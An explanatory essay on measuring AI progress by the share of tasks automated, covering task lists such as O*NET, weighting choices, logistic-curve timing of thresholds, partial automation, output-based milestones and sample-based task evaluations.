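# Measuring AI progress by the share of tasks automated when growth is gradual

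## What an automation share is, and why gradual growth blurs it

An automation share is the fraction of a stated set of tasks, weighted in a stated way, that AI does or could do. The set can be as wide as all the thinking work in the world economy or as narrow as the research inside one company. At 0%, AI has no part in the work, and at 100%, the work no longer needs people. A threshold is a value on that scale, for example 20%, chosen in advance to mark a milestone or trigger an action, such as publishing a warning or holding back a new model.

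Much of the automation share's appeal is that it is easy to understand. But when the share rises slowly, it is hard to say when it passed a threshold such as 20%, because nothing visible happens that day. Two people can agree on every fact about what AI does at work and still give dates years apart, because they counted different tasks or weighted them differently.

### Tasks, and the economists who started counting them

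*The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a capability that a worker brings to the job. Writing up an X-ray, for example, is a task that requires the skill of knowing anatomy. Arguments about AI are often about something like skills, such as whether it can reason or plan. An automation share avoids those arguments because it is based on the work produced.

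Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, define automation as the development and adoption of technology that lets capital (machines and software) replace labour in a range of tasks. Their example is making a shirt, which involves designing it, extracting the fibres, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping the accounts, and marketing, transporting and selling the shirt. A person or a machine can do each of these tasks. A power loom automates the weaving but not the design, so it makes sense to measure the automation of shirt-making as a fraction of its tasks rather than as a yes or no.

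Acemoglu and Restrepo put this into a model. They line up all tasks from N − 1 to N, a range of length one, with the tasks that favour people most at the top. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of the tasks is N − I, which leaves machines with 1 − (N − I). When engineers automate another task, I rises and so does the machines' share. N can rise too, as new kinds of work appear at the top and old ones drop off the bottom, and this lowers the machines' share. If I and N rise at the same pace, the share stays constant while machines keep taking over tasks, so anyone tracking only the share would miss the automation.

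In earlier work that they cite, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. The definition needs the phrase "a stated set of tasks" because the automated share of the tasks that existed in 2020 and the automated share of the tasks that exist today can move in different directions.

Autor, Levy and Murnane had already moved from model to measurement in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They treated a job as a series of tasks and argued that computers could do the "routine" ones, meaning tasks that a machine can carry out by following explicit rules, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. They counted driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque among the tasks computers could not do. Software now does both, so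 a list of tasks beyond machines soon goes out of date. To test the idea, they matched task descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government catalogue of jobs, with survey data on workers from 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s on, most of all in the industries that were computerizing fastest.

### The standard list

The Dictionary's successor is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free online database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It has detailed entries for 923 occupations, and most attempts to quantify automation across the whole economy use it at some point.

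In the August 2026 release, O*NET's *Task Statements* file held 18,838 tasks, or roughly twenty per occupation, and each task belongs to exactly one occupation. The file labels a task "core" if it has a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0, and "supplemental" otherwise. In an earlier edition, the tasks for heart specialists include calculating valve areas from measurements of blood flow and answering patients' questions about their health.

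Each of those takes up one row, so a plain count gives a formula and an open-ended conversation the same weight. Anyone who reports a share therefore has to say how they weighted the tasks. Suppose an office has ten tasks that fill a forty-hour week, and AI takes over two tasks that filled two of those hours. The automation share is 20% by count and 5% by working time, and both figures are correct.

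The list also changes between editions. The earlier edition had 18,796 rows, 42 fewer than the August one. The August release also included new task ratings for 205 occupations and "emerging tasks" for 49, according to the program's log, *What's New?* (2026).

The entries can also be very vague. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, criticizes the first task listed for the occupation closest to a researcher at a leading AI company: "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Nearly everything such a researcher does would fit that description, so nobody could say whether AI has automated it. A list that has to cover the entire US economy probably cannot be much more specific, so Epoch AI drafted a separate, finer list for AI research alone.

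### Who uses these milestones

Forecasters use automation shares to estimate when full automation will arrive. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, simulated the growth of computing power, algorithms and investment to estimate when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks (2043 in the median run) and how long it would take to go from 20% to 100%. Davidson also assumes that once AI could automate about 6% of tasks by value, the world "wakes up" to AI's economic potential and investment grows faster, so changing that threshold changes the estimated dates.

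Other forecasters would like to extrapolate the automation share. At present they mostly extrapolate other measures, such as computing power or the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI calls this practice of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting". Computing power is easy to measure, but forecasters can only guess how much of it equals a top AI researcher. The fraction of research tasks that AI has taken over is much closer to what they want to know, if anyone can measure it.

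For AI companies, the automation share that matters most is that of their own AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI models. A company's progress may speed up as its models do more of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how much of its AI R&D its models perform. Campbell (2026) reported the 26% figure under the headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, though leading a piece of work is not the same as doing it alone.

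Companies also build safety arguments around points on this scale, and gradual growth has already caused a problem for one of them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. One of its objections was that the overall argument missed the possibility that AI R&D could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. This objection seems right, and it applies well beyond this report. If the danger is acceleration, and acceleration can begin when 40% or 60% of tasks are automated, then a trigger set at 100% is reached only after the acceleration has begun.

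Economists use task shares to estimate how many workers AI might affect and how much it might add to growth over a decade, but a share alone is not enough for either estimate. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that some automation displaces a lot of labour for a modest gain in productivity, especially where wages were already low and the machine is only slightly better than the workers.

### A jump and a slope

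Suppose a committee must decide what share of tasks AI has to automate before an emergency measure takes effect. One member proposes 5%, another 20%, and another 50%. If AI goes from doing almost nothing to doing almost everything within a few weeks, the choice hardly matters, because AI would cross every reasonable threshold at nearly the same date under any reasonable way of counting. If the share takes decades to climb, the 5% and 50% thresholds would trigger the measure many years apart and in different circumstances, so they amount to different policies.

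*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two patterns of AI progress. In a crashing wave, AI goes in a short time from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at everything at once. The paper's tests on text-based work mostly showed a rising tide. A crashing wave is abrupt for the people whose tasks it affects, but the overall share of tasks automated still rises gradually if small waves hit different parts of the economy one after another.

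### A curve to calculate with

To see how far apart the dates can lie, it helps to have a specific curve. The usual choice for something that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off is the S-shaped logistic curve:

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here s is the automation share at time t (in years), t₀ is the date when the share is 50%, and k sets the pace. The share grows at a rate of k·s(1 − s) per year, so it grows fastest at 50% and slowly near 0% and 100%.

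The time between any two shares follows in a few lines. Divide the share by what remains:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = e^{k(t-t_0)}$$

Take logarithms of both sides and solve for t:

$$t = t_0 + \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Now write this once for a lower share a and once for a higher share b, and subtract. The t₀ drops out, and what remains is the time from a to b:

$$T(a,b) = \frac{\ln\frac{b}{1-b}-\ln\frac{a}{1-a}}{k}$$

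In a hypothetical slow world, k is 0.3 a year, and in a hypothetical fast world it is 1.5 a year. For the climb from 20% to 80%, the numerator is ln 4 − ln 0.25, or about 2.77. Dividing by k gives 9.2 years in the slow world and 1.8 years in the fast one.

| Rise in the share | Slow world (k = 0.3) | Fast world (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 5.2 years | 1.0 year |
| 20% to 50% | 4.6 years | 0.9 years |
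| 50% to 80% | 4.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 80% to 95% | 5.2 years | 1.0 year |
| 95% to 99% | 5.5 years | 1.1 years |

So the committee members who wanted 5% and 50% would pick dates almost ten years apart in the slow world and about two years apart in the fast one. In an abrupt world with k = 30, the dates would be five weeks apart.

When the share reaches 20%, it is rising by about 0.4 percentage points a month in the slow world and about 2 points a month in the fast world. The faster rate is dramatic by the standards of economic history, but a single month's rise would still be hard to detect in a survey with an error of a few points. Both worlds count as gradual here because the share never jumps, even though in the fast world it goes from 20% to 80% in less time than many governments need to pass a law.

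The curve is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that the real share follows it, and there are decent reasons to think it won't. Its k is fixed, whereas in Davidson's simulation AI helps develop better AI, so the pace picks up along the way. It is symmetrical, and real adoption need not be. It leaves out the new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, which can push a share back down. The values of k are round numbers that make the two worlds clearly different, and no one has estimated them from data.

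The curve also never reaches 100%, so anyone who calculates with it has to say which number counts as "nearly full". Going from 20% to 99% takes about 20 years in the slow world and 4 in the fast one, and reaching 99.9% takes another 7.7 and 1.5 years respectively. The curve is never at zero either, so it has no natural starting point for automation.

### What people have to decide

A jump would make three decisions unimportant. Gradual growth hands them back to people.

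Anyone measuring an automation share has to choose which tasks to count, how to weight them, and whether AI must already be doing them or only be able to. In the office with ten tasks, that choice alone made the difference between 20% and 5%, a gap that corresponds to five years in the slow world.

A statement such as "full automation took six years" is meaningless without the automation share chosen as the starting point. Someone who starts counting at 5% will report a much longer transition than someone who starts at 50%, even if they agree on the facts.

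Someone has to decide what automation share should trigger action, usually without knowing k. If a government starts a five-year program when the share reaches 50%, the share will be around 82% by the time the program ends in the slow world, and 99.9% in the fast world.

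## Deciding what the percentage counts

A claim such as "AI has automated 20% of tasks" depends on which tasks count, how much weight each gets, whether AI must be doing them or only able to, how well and how cheaply it must do them, and whether the list of tasks may change over time. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, the forecaster Cotra (2026) warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

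### One team, nine percentages

A hypothetical team of analysts illustrates how much these choices can change the percentage. The team has five tasks, which would take people 100 hours a week without AI. "AI success" is the fraction of attempts in which AI, working alone, meets the team's standard.

| Task | Hours a week | Pay per hour | Weekly pay | AI success | Handed to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
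| Answering routine queries | 5 | $20 | $100 | 98% | Yes |
| Filing reports | 5 | $20 | $100 | 97% | Yes |
| Cleaning data | 20 | $30 | $600 | 95% | No |
| Analysing data | 40 | $60 | $2,400 | 70% | No |
| Meeting clients | 30 | $60 | $1,800 | 10% | No |
| Total | 100 | | $5,000 | | |

The deployed share is the share of tasks AI does in real work. The capability share is the share AI could readily take over, whether or not it has done so, and it depends on the level of success required.

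| What counts as automated | By number of tasks | By hours | By pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI already does it (deployed share) | 2 of 5 = 40% | 10 of 100 = 10% | $200 of $5,000 = 4% |
| AI succeeds at least 95% of the time (capability share) | 3 of 5 = 60% | 30 of 100 = 30% | $800 of $5,000 = 16% |
| AI succeeds at least 70% of the time (capability share) | 4 of 5 = 80% | 70 of 100 = 70% | $3,200 of $5,000 = 64% |

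All nine figures are correct, and they range from 4% to 80%. If the team's manager had promised to act at 20%, she or he would have to act under six of them. In this example, the easy tasks are the short, badly paid ones, which raises the share measured by number of tasks and lowers the share measured by pay. Not all real occupations follow this pattern, but the gaps between their figures can be just as large.

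### Which tasks go on the list

The set of tasks should match the decision that depends on it. A labour ministry may want the share of all work in the economy, but so much of that work is physical that the figure could stay low even if office work changed completely. Counting only cognitive work avoids this problem and suits forecasts about software. Someone choosing a training course needs the figure for one occupation. Anyone worried that AI will speed up its own development needs the figure for AI R&D, which employs so few people that AI could take over all of it and barely change the economy-wide figure.

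The percentage depends heavily on the denominator. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) modelled when it would be cost-effective to use computer vision, software that interprets images, for visual work. In their most favourable scenario, where a single system serves everyone in the United States who does the same task, automation covers 99.6% of the pay for visual work but less than 4% of all US pay.

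Some tasks also fall only partly within the boundary. Li and colleagues break down a light truck driver's vehicle inspection into about 20 visual checks, such as whether the oil level is adequate, but drivers may also listen to the engine and feel the tyres. To estimate what fraction of each task is visual, the researchers had the AI model GPT-4o propose a figure, which five people then reviewed. A milestone for "cognitive tasks" needs similar judgements about how much of each task is cognitive for nurses, chefs and electricians.

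### What each task weighs

Counting tasks is easy and needs no further data, but the result depends on how finely the work is divided. If the analysts' list had six separate tasks in place of "meeting clients", the capability share at the 95% bar would fall from 3 in 5 to 3 in 10 without any change in the work or the AI.

Working hours don't have that problem, but they are hard to get. O*NET records how often workers do a task and not how long it takes each time. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, filled the gap for 876 occupations. They took the frequencies from O*NET and asked GPT-5.2 which of two tasks takes longer to do once, for every pair of tasks in an occupation. Then they solved for durations that fit the resulting ranking and fill a seven-hour day:

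$$\sum_i f_i\,w_i = 7$$

Here f is how many times a day a worker does task i, and w is how many hours it takes each time. The task's share of working time is f × w divided by 7.

They applied these weights to estimates of which tasks are "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could greatly cut the time they take. For massage therapists, the usual weighting (1 for a core task, half for a supplemental one) gives 44%, because writing treatment plans and keeping records are exposed, but those tasks fill only 16% of the working day. Weighting by time also lowers the figure for forest and conservation workers, from 29% to about 4%. It raises the figure for actuaries from 37% to 89%, since they spend most of their time calculating and analysing. Of the 25 most exposed occupations, 11 leave the list when time replaces the usual weights, and nine of those are clerical or customer service jobs.

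The 89% should be read with some caution. For 64% of occupations, the constraints conflicted and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to drop part of the ranking. They also asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank their own tasks. These rankings correlated with the model's at 0.50 to 0.66, about as closely as individual workers' rankings matched their own group's. The results support the order of the tasks more than the exact shares. Still, an error of several points would leave the 89% far from the massage therapists' 44%.

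Weighting by pay multiplies the hours spent on each task by what an employer pays per hour. It suits questions about money, such as how much a company could save, but it counts an hour of a lawyer's time as much as several hours of a cleaner's. Weighting by hours is better for a government that wants to know how many people's days will change.

Automation also changes pay and prices, which makes them flawed weights. Suppose AI takes over the analysts' three easiest tasks and does them for a total of $20 a week, down from $800 when people did them. Measured by current spending, the automated share is only $20 out of $4,220, or about 0.5%, because AI made those tasks so much cheaper. Weights from a fixed base year solve this, since the share stays at 16% under the analysts' old weights. That is a good reason to weight tasks by their economic value in 2020, as Davidson does.

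### Able to do it, or doing it

In March 2026 Anthropic compared a measure of capability with a measure of deployment. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while people were using Claude at work for 33%. Raters had also judged that a language model could at least double the speed of authorizing drug refills for pharmacies, but Anthropic had not seen Claude doing this task. Legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checks can all limit the use of models for tasks they could speed up.

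For a warning or a safety trigger, the capability share is usually the better choice, because a company can raise the deployed share to match it just by deciding to hand the work over. The deployed share measures what has already changed. It is easier to defend because it is based on what people did rather than on opinions about what AI could do, although a single company's records omit work that people do with other products. A deployed share also needs a rule for counting work in which AI only helps. Anthropic gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use in which AI assists a person.

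"Could" is also ambiguous. The theoretical scores come from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in which GPT-4 rated O*NET tasks by whether a language model could halve the time they take without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this directly, one half if it would need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) examined the effect of the half score in *Who Counts as Exposed?*. In the 2023 ratings, 13.5% of tasks scored 1 and another 41.4% scored one half. The exposed share of tasks is therefore about 14% if the half-scored tasks are excluded and about 55% if they count in full.

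The effect on headlines is larger still. Mouchel and colleagues counted US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 on the 2023 ratings:

| Credit for tasks that need extra software or image understanding | Workers in highly exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. Mouchel and colleagues call the choice normative and say that no data can settle it. That seems right for a general index, but someone setting a milestone can avoid much of the problem by adding a condition to "could", such as "with software already on sale" or "after at most six months of integration work".

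These scores also measure something weaker than automation. A task that takes half as long with AI still needs a person, so 55% exposed does not mean 55% automated.

### How well, how cheaply and how many copies

The analysts' capability share by hours rose from 30% to 70% when the required success rate dropped from 95% to 70%. The right threshold depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone can spot it. A wrong answer to a routine query may only require an apology, but a wrong analysis could lead the client to leave.

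Anthropic tried adjusting for success in January 2026, using conversations from the previous November. Before the adjustment, it had found that Claude was used for at least a quarter of tasks in 36% of jobs in early 2025, and in 49% after pooling data from later reports. Pooling can only raise that figure, since a task stays on the list once anyone has used Claude for it. When Anthropic weighted tasks by working time and by how often Claude succeeded, data entry keyers and radiologists were more affected than in the simple count, and teachers and software developers were less affected. The same kind of correction cut its estimate of AI's boost to US productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2. Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded, so the correction may be too small.

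The definition should include cost because someone willing to pay for enough attempts and checks can reach almost any success rate. In her predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses the rule of thumb that the AI can spend about as much as a person would charge for the same task. This works well in a rich country, but the same AI system may fail the test where wages are low, because its budget would be smaller.

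Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, built such local conditions into their measure. They had a language model judge 18,797 O*NET tasks in each of 124 countries, counting a task as exposed if current technology could take over a significant part of it at sufficient quality, reliability and cost. The exposed share ran from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43% of the judgements would have been "exposed" by the US standard but were "not exposed" under local conditions. The Atlas also counts automation by robots and ordinary software, and AI is central to only about 35% of the exposed tasks in the poorest countries, so its figures don't measure automation by AI alone.

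The percentage also depends on how many copies of the AI can run at once. Across a thousand teams like the analysts', AI would meet the 95% bar on 30,000 hours of work a week. If the world's chips can run only enough copies for 3,000 of those hours, AI can do 30% of any one team's work but only 3% of the work of all the teams combined. Anyone making a claim about the whole economy should therefore specify whether the percentage counts all the work a single copy could do or only the work there are enough copies to do.

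### When AI does part of a task

So far each task has been either automated or not, but firms often hand over only part of one. Li and colleagues explain why with a cost equation, which in simplified form is:

$$C = (1-\delta r)\,L + \kappa$$

L is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, and δ is the fraction of the task that AI could technically do. AI takes over a share r of that fraction. The AI system costs κ, which rises with r. A firm that minimizes its spending raises r until any further increase would add more to the cost of AI than it saves in pay.

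The last steps toward full automation tend to require the most resources. Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of model size, amount of data and difficulty, and fitted a curve to the results. For sorting images into two kinds, a small system could replace about 80% of the human work. A system with 20 times the model size, four times the data and five times the training steps could replace 91%. With 500 kinds of image, the same increase in resources raised the share from 35% to 75%.

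The analysts' largest task shows how a firm would decide. People cost $2,400 a week for analysing data, and δ is 1 for simplicity.

| Part of the analysis handed to AI | Pay saved | Cost of AI | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $1,200 | $400 | $800 |
| 80% | $1,920 | $1,300 | $620 |
| All | $2,400 | $3,500 | −$1,100 |

Suppose a team automates half of a task that takes 40% of its hours, although AI could do all of it at a high enough price. The team also fully automates queries, filing and data cleaning, which together take 30% of its hours. Counting only fully automated tasks gives 30% by hours, while counting every task that uses any AI gives 70%. Counting the hours AI has taken over gives 30 + 20, or 50%.

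A yes-or-no count also turns a gradual change into a sudden one. If AI's part in the analysis rises from nothing to 99% over five years, the whole-task count stays at 30% until the last person stops doing the analysis, then jumps to 70%. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen often. Where firms in one industry share a system but stop short of full automation, the system takes over 93% of the visual work on average, yet a whole-task count would record zero automation in every such case.

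Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, but how common it will be is less clear. Their figures support the conclusion when each firm has to build its own system. In that case, AI takes over visual tasks worth 10.8% of the pay for such work, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full. But when one system serves the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8% of that pay, because thousands of users split the cost of the last improvements. The researchers treat that scenario as an upper limit, although many firms now rent the same few general models, which looks more like sharing a system than building one alone.

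Difficulty matters as well as scale. With systems shared across an industry, AI can fully take over nearly all of airport security screeners' visual work, which fills about 24% of their time. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on two visual tasks with more than 250 possible categories, such as identifying species. AI would take over less than half of that work and fully automate neither task.

Grades offer a way to record this without estimating exact hours. Garg and colleagues use four:

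| Level | What technology can do with the core of the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that would credibly shift work away from people |
| 1 | Help, without materially reducing the human work |
| 2 | Take over a significant part, while people remain central |
| 3 | Take over a large part or nearly all of it |

The Atlas counts levels 2 and 3 as exposed. Anyone quoting its percentage should say so, because counting only level 3 gives a smaller number from the same judgements. A finer scale, from 0 (AI not used) to 5 (AI works alone), suits records of real work better.

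### A fixed list or a changing one

Two years later, AI does the analysts' queries, filing and data cleaning, while people still do the analysis and meet the clients. They also have a new task, checking the AI's work, which takes 20 hours a week.

| Which list | Automated hours | All hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five tasks | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Everything the team gets done now, by people or AI | 30 | 120 | 25% |
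| Only what the people say they do now | 0 | 90 | 0% |

A careless survey could mistakenly find that 0% of tasks are automated. O*NET asks workers about their jobs, so a task may drop off its list once no worker does it, and the statistics would then leave out the most thoroughly automated work.

A fixed list is safer for a threshold because everyone knows in advance what will count, and nobody can delay or hasten the crossing by editing the list. Li and colleagues also hold the list fixed, and they state that their model leaves out new tasks that AI creates. But a fixed list gradually goes out of date. Its percentage could reach 100% while people work full-time on tasks that nobody had thought of when the list was written. An updated list describes the present better, but new tasks can hold its percentage down, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

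It is probably best to tie the threshold to a task list from a stated date and publish a second figure for an updated list. Cost is no longer much of a reason not to update. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues spent $250 on AI to rank the tasks of 876 occupations. Mouchel and colleagues, partly because researchers were still using the 2023 ratings in 2026, designed their index to recompute itself on a schedule and keep every earlier release, so that anyone can compare two dates task by task.

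### Removing the people

Cotra avoids the list by asking how far output would fall if all the people in a sector stopped working and only the machines kept running. Farm output would fall by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle without people. Taking away those machines instead would probably cut harvests by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because most of the harvest depends on both people and machines.

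Three milestones follow from the question, and Cotra's definition of "full automation of AI R&D" falls between two of them:

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Removing the people cuts output by less than 100% |
| Parity | Removing the AI cuts output by more than removing the people does |
| Full automation of AI R&D | Without its technical staff, the leading AI company's progress slows by less than 25% |
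| Supremacy | Removing the people raises output |

Chess has reached supremacy. A person paired with a chess program can still draw against another program by accepting every move their own program suggests, but the person adds only cost. At parity, people may still be better than AI at many important parts of the work, even though losing all AI labour would do more harm than losing all human labour.

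Cotra's test avoids most of the decisions in this section. It needs no task list or weights, new tasks need no special handling, and a half-automated task counts for whatever difference it makes to output. It also accounts for bottlenecks, which a task share misses. If AI took over 70% of the analysts' hours, but only the analysts could meet clients and the team earned nothing without those meetings, removing the analysts would still cut output by 100%. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise treats the share of tasks as one of three factors that determine how much AI speeds up research, along with how productive AI is at those tasks and how tight the bottlenecks are.

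Every statement about these milestones is an informed guess, because no company will dismiss its research staff to find out whether AI has reached them. Adequacy is especially hard to notice because, as Cotra points out, nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems that could only just manage it. In April 2026 she thought that AI agents left to do AI R&D alone would probably get stuck and bring progress to a halt within weeks, but she would not have been totally shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy. Earlier that year, on her Planned Obsolescence blog, she had put the chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2026 at 10%.

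The 25% rule also doesn't specify which benchmarks count as progress or how long to wait before measuring, and Cotra calls the number itself "pretty arbitrary". If the agents would take weeks to get stuck, a five-day test might find hardly any slowdown. A company could try a smaller version by giving one research project to AI agents alone for three months and a similar one to a normal team. That would be worth doing, though the agents would still benefit from tools, data and plans that people elsewhere in the company maintain.

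## Testing AI on a sample of tasks

No company will send its researchers home to see how far output falls, but anyone can give an AI system some of their tasks and check the results. The tester draws tasks from a list such as O*NET and has AI attempt each one. Experienced workers then grade the results, or the tester grades them against a rubric, which is a checklist of what good work must contain. After setting a pass mark, the tester works out how often AI reaches it on each task, weights the tasks and adds them up. The adding up can go two ways:

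$$S_{\text{average}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i \qquad\qquad S_{\text{bar}} = \sum_{i:\;p_i \ge c} w_i$$

p is AI's success rate on task i, w is the task's weight (the weights sum to one), and c is the success rate a task needs to count as automated. The left-hand formula gives an average success rate, and the right-hand one a capability share. For the hypothetical analysts in the previous section, with tasks weighted by hours, the average success rate is 60%, but the capability share is 30% or 70%, depending on c. Testers mostly publish average success rates, which readers tend to mistake for capability shares.

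### Grading 6,648 office tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports the broadest test so far. The team started with the 18,786 tasks in an edition of O*NET and had GPT-4 pick out those where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. That left 11,768 tasks, or 62.6%. GPT-5 then turned each task into concrete examples of about 150 words, with all the information needed to do the work. Forty-one language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words.

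The researchers used the survey platform Prolific to recruit graders in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each grader confirmed that an example was realistic, then graded five models' answers without knowing that AI had written them. The researchers discarded and re-collected about 43% of the initial data because graders had failed attention checks, rushed or contradicted themselves. The final dataset contained 60,845 grades on 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

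Grades ran from 1 (start from scratch) to 9, based on how a manager would probably judge the answer. The main pass mark was 7, meaning the manager could use the answer without editing it.

| Pass mark | Meaning | Answers that passed | If the tasks GPT-4 screened out count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | Usable as it is, minimum quality | 60% | 38% |
| 8 or more | At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 31% |
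| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% | 17% |

If a committee had chosen a 50% threshold, the results would have crossed it at the lowest pass mark, fallen just short at the middle one, and fallen far short at the highest.

The last column multiplies each pass rate by 62.6% to give a rough share of all tasks, because the sample contains only work that a language model could plausibly help with. Even 38% is probably too high for these models, since many of the sampled tasks are only partly text and the models had to do only the part that ends in a written answer.

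The sample also leaves out much of what makes office work awkward. Each example came with all the necessary information, so the models never had to open a file, navigate unfamiliar software or ask a client a question, a limitation Mertens and colleagues acknowledge. In many jobs, working out what the client wants and finding the right spreadsheet take longer than writing the answer, so a model could do very well on this test and still need a person to prepare its work.

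The 60% in the table is an average across old and new models, large and small. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models at the time rose from roughly 60% (the match is a coincidence) in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continues, the best models will succeed on 88% to 97% of attempts by 2030, depending on task length. The projection is 85% to 96% at the pass mark of 8, and 78% to 91% at 9.

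The projection uses the same S-shaped curve as the slow and fast worlds earlier. Going from 60% to 70% in fifteen months corresponds to a k of about 0.35 a year, close to the slow world's 0.3. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. I'd be wary of relying on that label when making plans.

 The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and on other tests progress has sped up since then.

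### Why a flat slope means gradual automation

To see how success depends on the length of a task, Mertens and colleagues fitted this curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\log_{10} T$$

T is how long the task takes a person, and β is the slope. They found a β of −0.27, so when a task is ten times as long, the success rate falls only from 60% to about 53%. When they fitted the same curve to METR's data on software tasks, the slope was −1.08, which would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34%.

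Suppose an AI system succeeds half the time on 10-hour tasks, and a year later its successor succeeds half the time on 100-hour tasks. How much that changes depends on the slope:

| Slope | 1-hour tasks | 10-hour tasks | 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 (text tasks) | 57% → 63% | 50% → 57% | 43% → 50% |
| −1.08 (METR's software tasks) | 75% → 90% | 50% → 75% | 25% → 50% |
| −5 (hypothetical crashing wave) | 99% → nearly 100% | 50% → 99% | 1% → 50% |

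In the bottom row, people who do 10-hour tasks see AI's success rate on them rise from about 50% to nearly 100% in a year. In the top row, which shows the rising tide, the same tenfold gain in task length raises the success rate on any task by at most 7 percentage points, and short and long tasks both improve.

In the MIT data, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This sounds more dramatic than it is. Success rates barely change with task length, so a tiny improvement in success greatly increases the length of task that models can do at a given rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate. At an 80% success rate, the feasible length never got past about five minutes in the period they studied.

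The researchers tested several explanations for why their slope is so much flatter than METR's. Dropping METR's shortest tasks barely changed METR's slope (−0.99). Errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large, typically by a factor of 5.5, to account for the gap. Most individual models had flat curves too, so pooling them did not create the pattern. The researchers think the most likely reason is that much office work lacks the definite right answer that most of METR's tasks have.

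Another possibility is that the graders missed mistakes in the longer tasks. A tenth of the grades are for work that would take a person 25 hours or more, but the grader saw at most 700 words and couldn't try out the advice. If errors are harder to spot in long work, the curve will look flatter than it should. But the 700-word limit may also make the curve look steeper, by hurting answers that needed more room.

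The slope also varies by occupation. It is −0.39 for personal care and service, but the researchers could not distinguish it from zero in about half of the job families. Pass rates vary less, from 49.8% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the test covered only the written part of the job.

### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of tasks

Epoch AI ran a much smaller test that kept more of the messiness of real work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI graded them by the standards it applies to employees. The collection is called the Epoch Automation Reports.

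In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. Epoch AI would hand over a task only if a model met 100% of the rubric, and a manager would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task, so the share of whole tasks automated was zero.

A model's average score does not show what share of tasks it automates. For example, two hypothetical models could both average 65% on the same 20 tasks. One meets 65% of the items on each task, so it automates none of them. The other meets every item on 13 tasks and no items on the remaining seven, so it automates 65% of the tasks.

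The relationship between the two measures can also be very uneven over time. Suppose each task has ten rubric items, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. The chance of a perfect result is then the rubric score raised to the tenth power:

| Rubric score | Tasks with every item met |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figures would differ. Still, someone watching a rubric score rise from 90% to 95% could easily miss that the share of finished tasks had grown from about a third to well over half.

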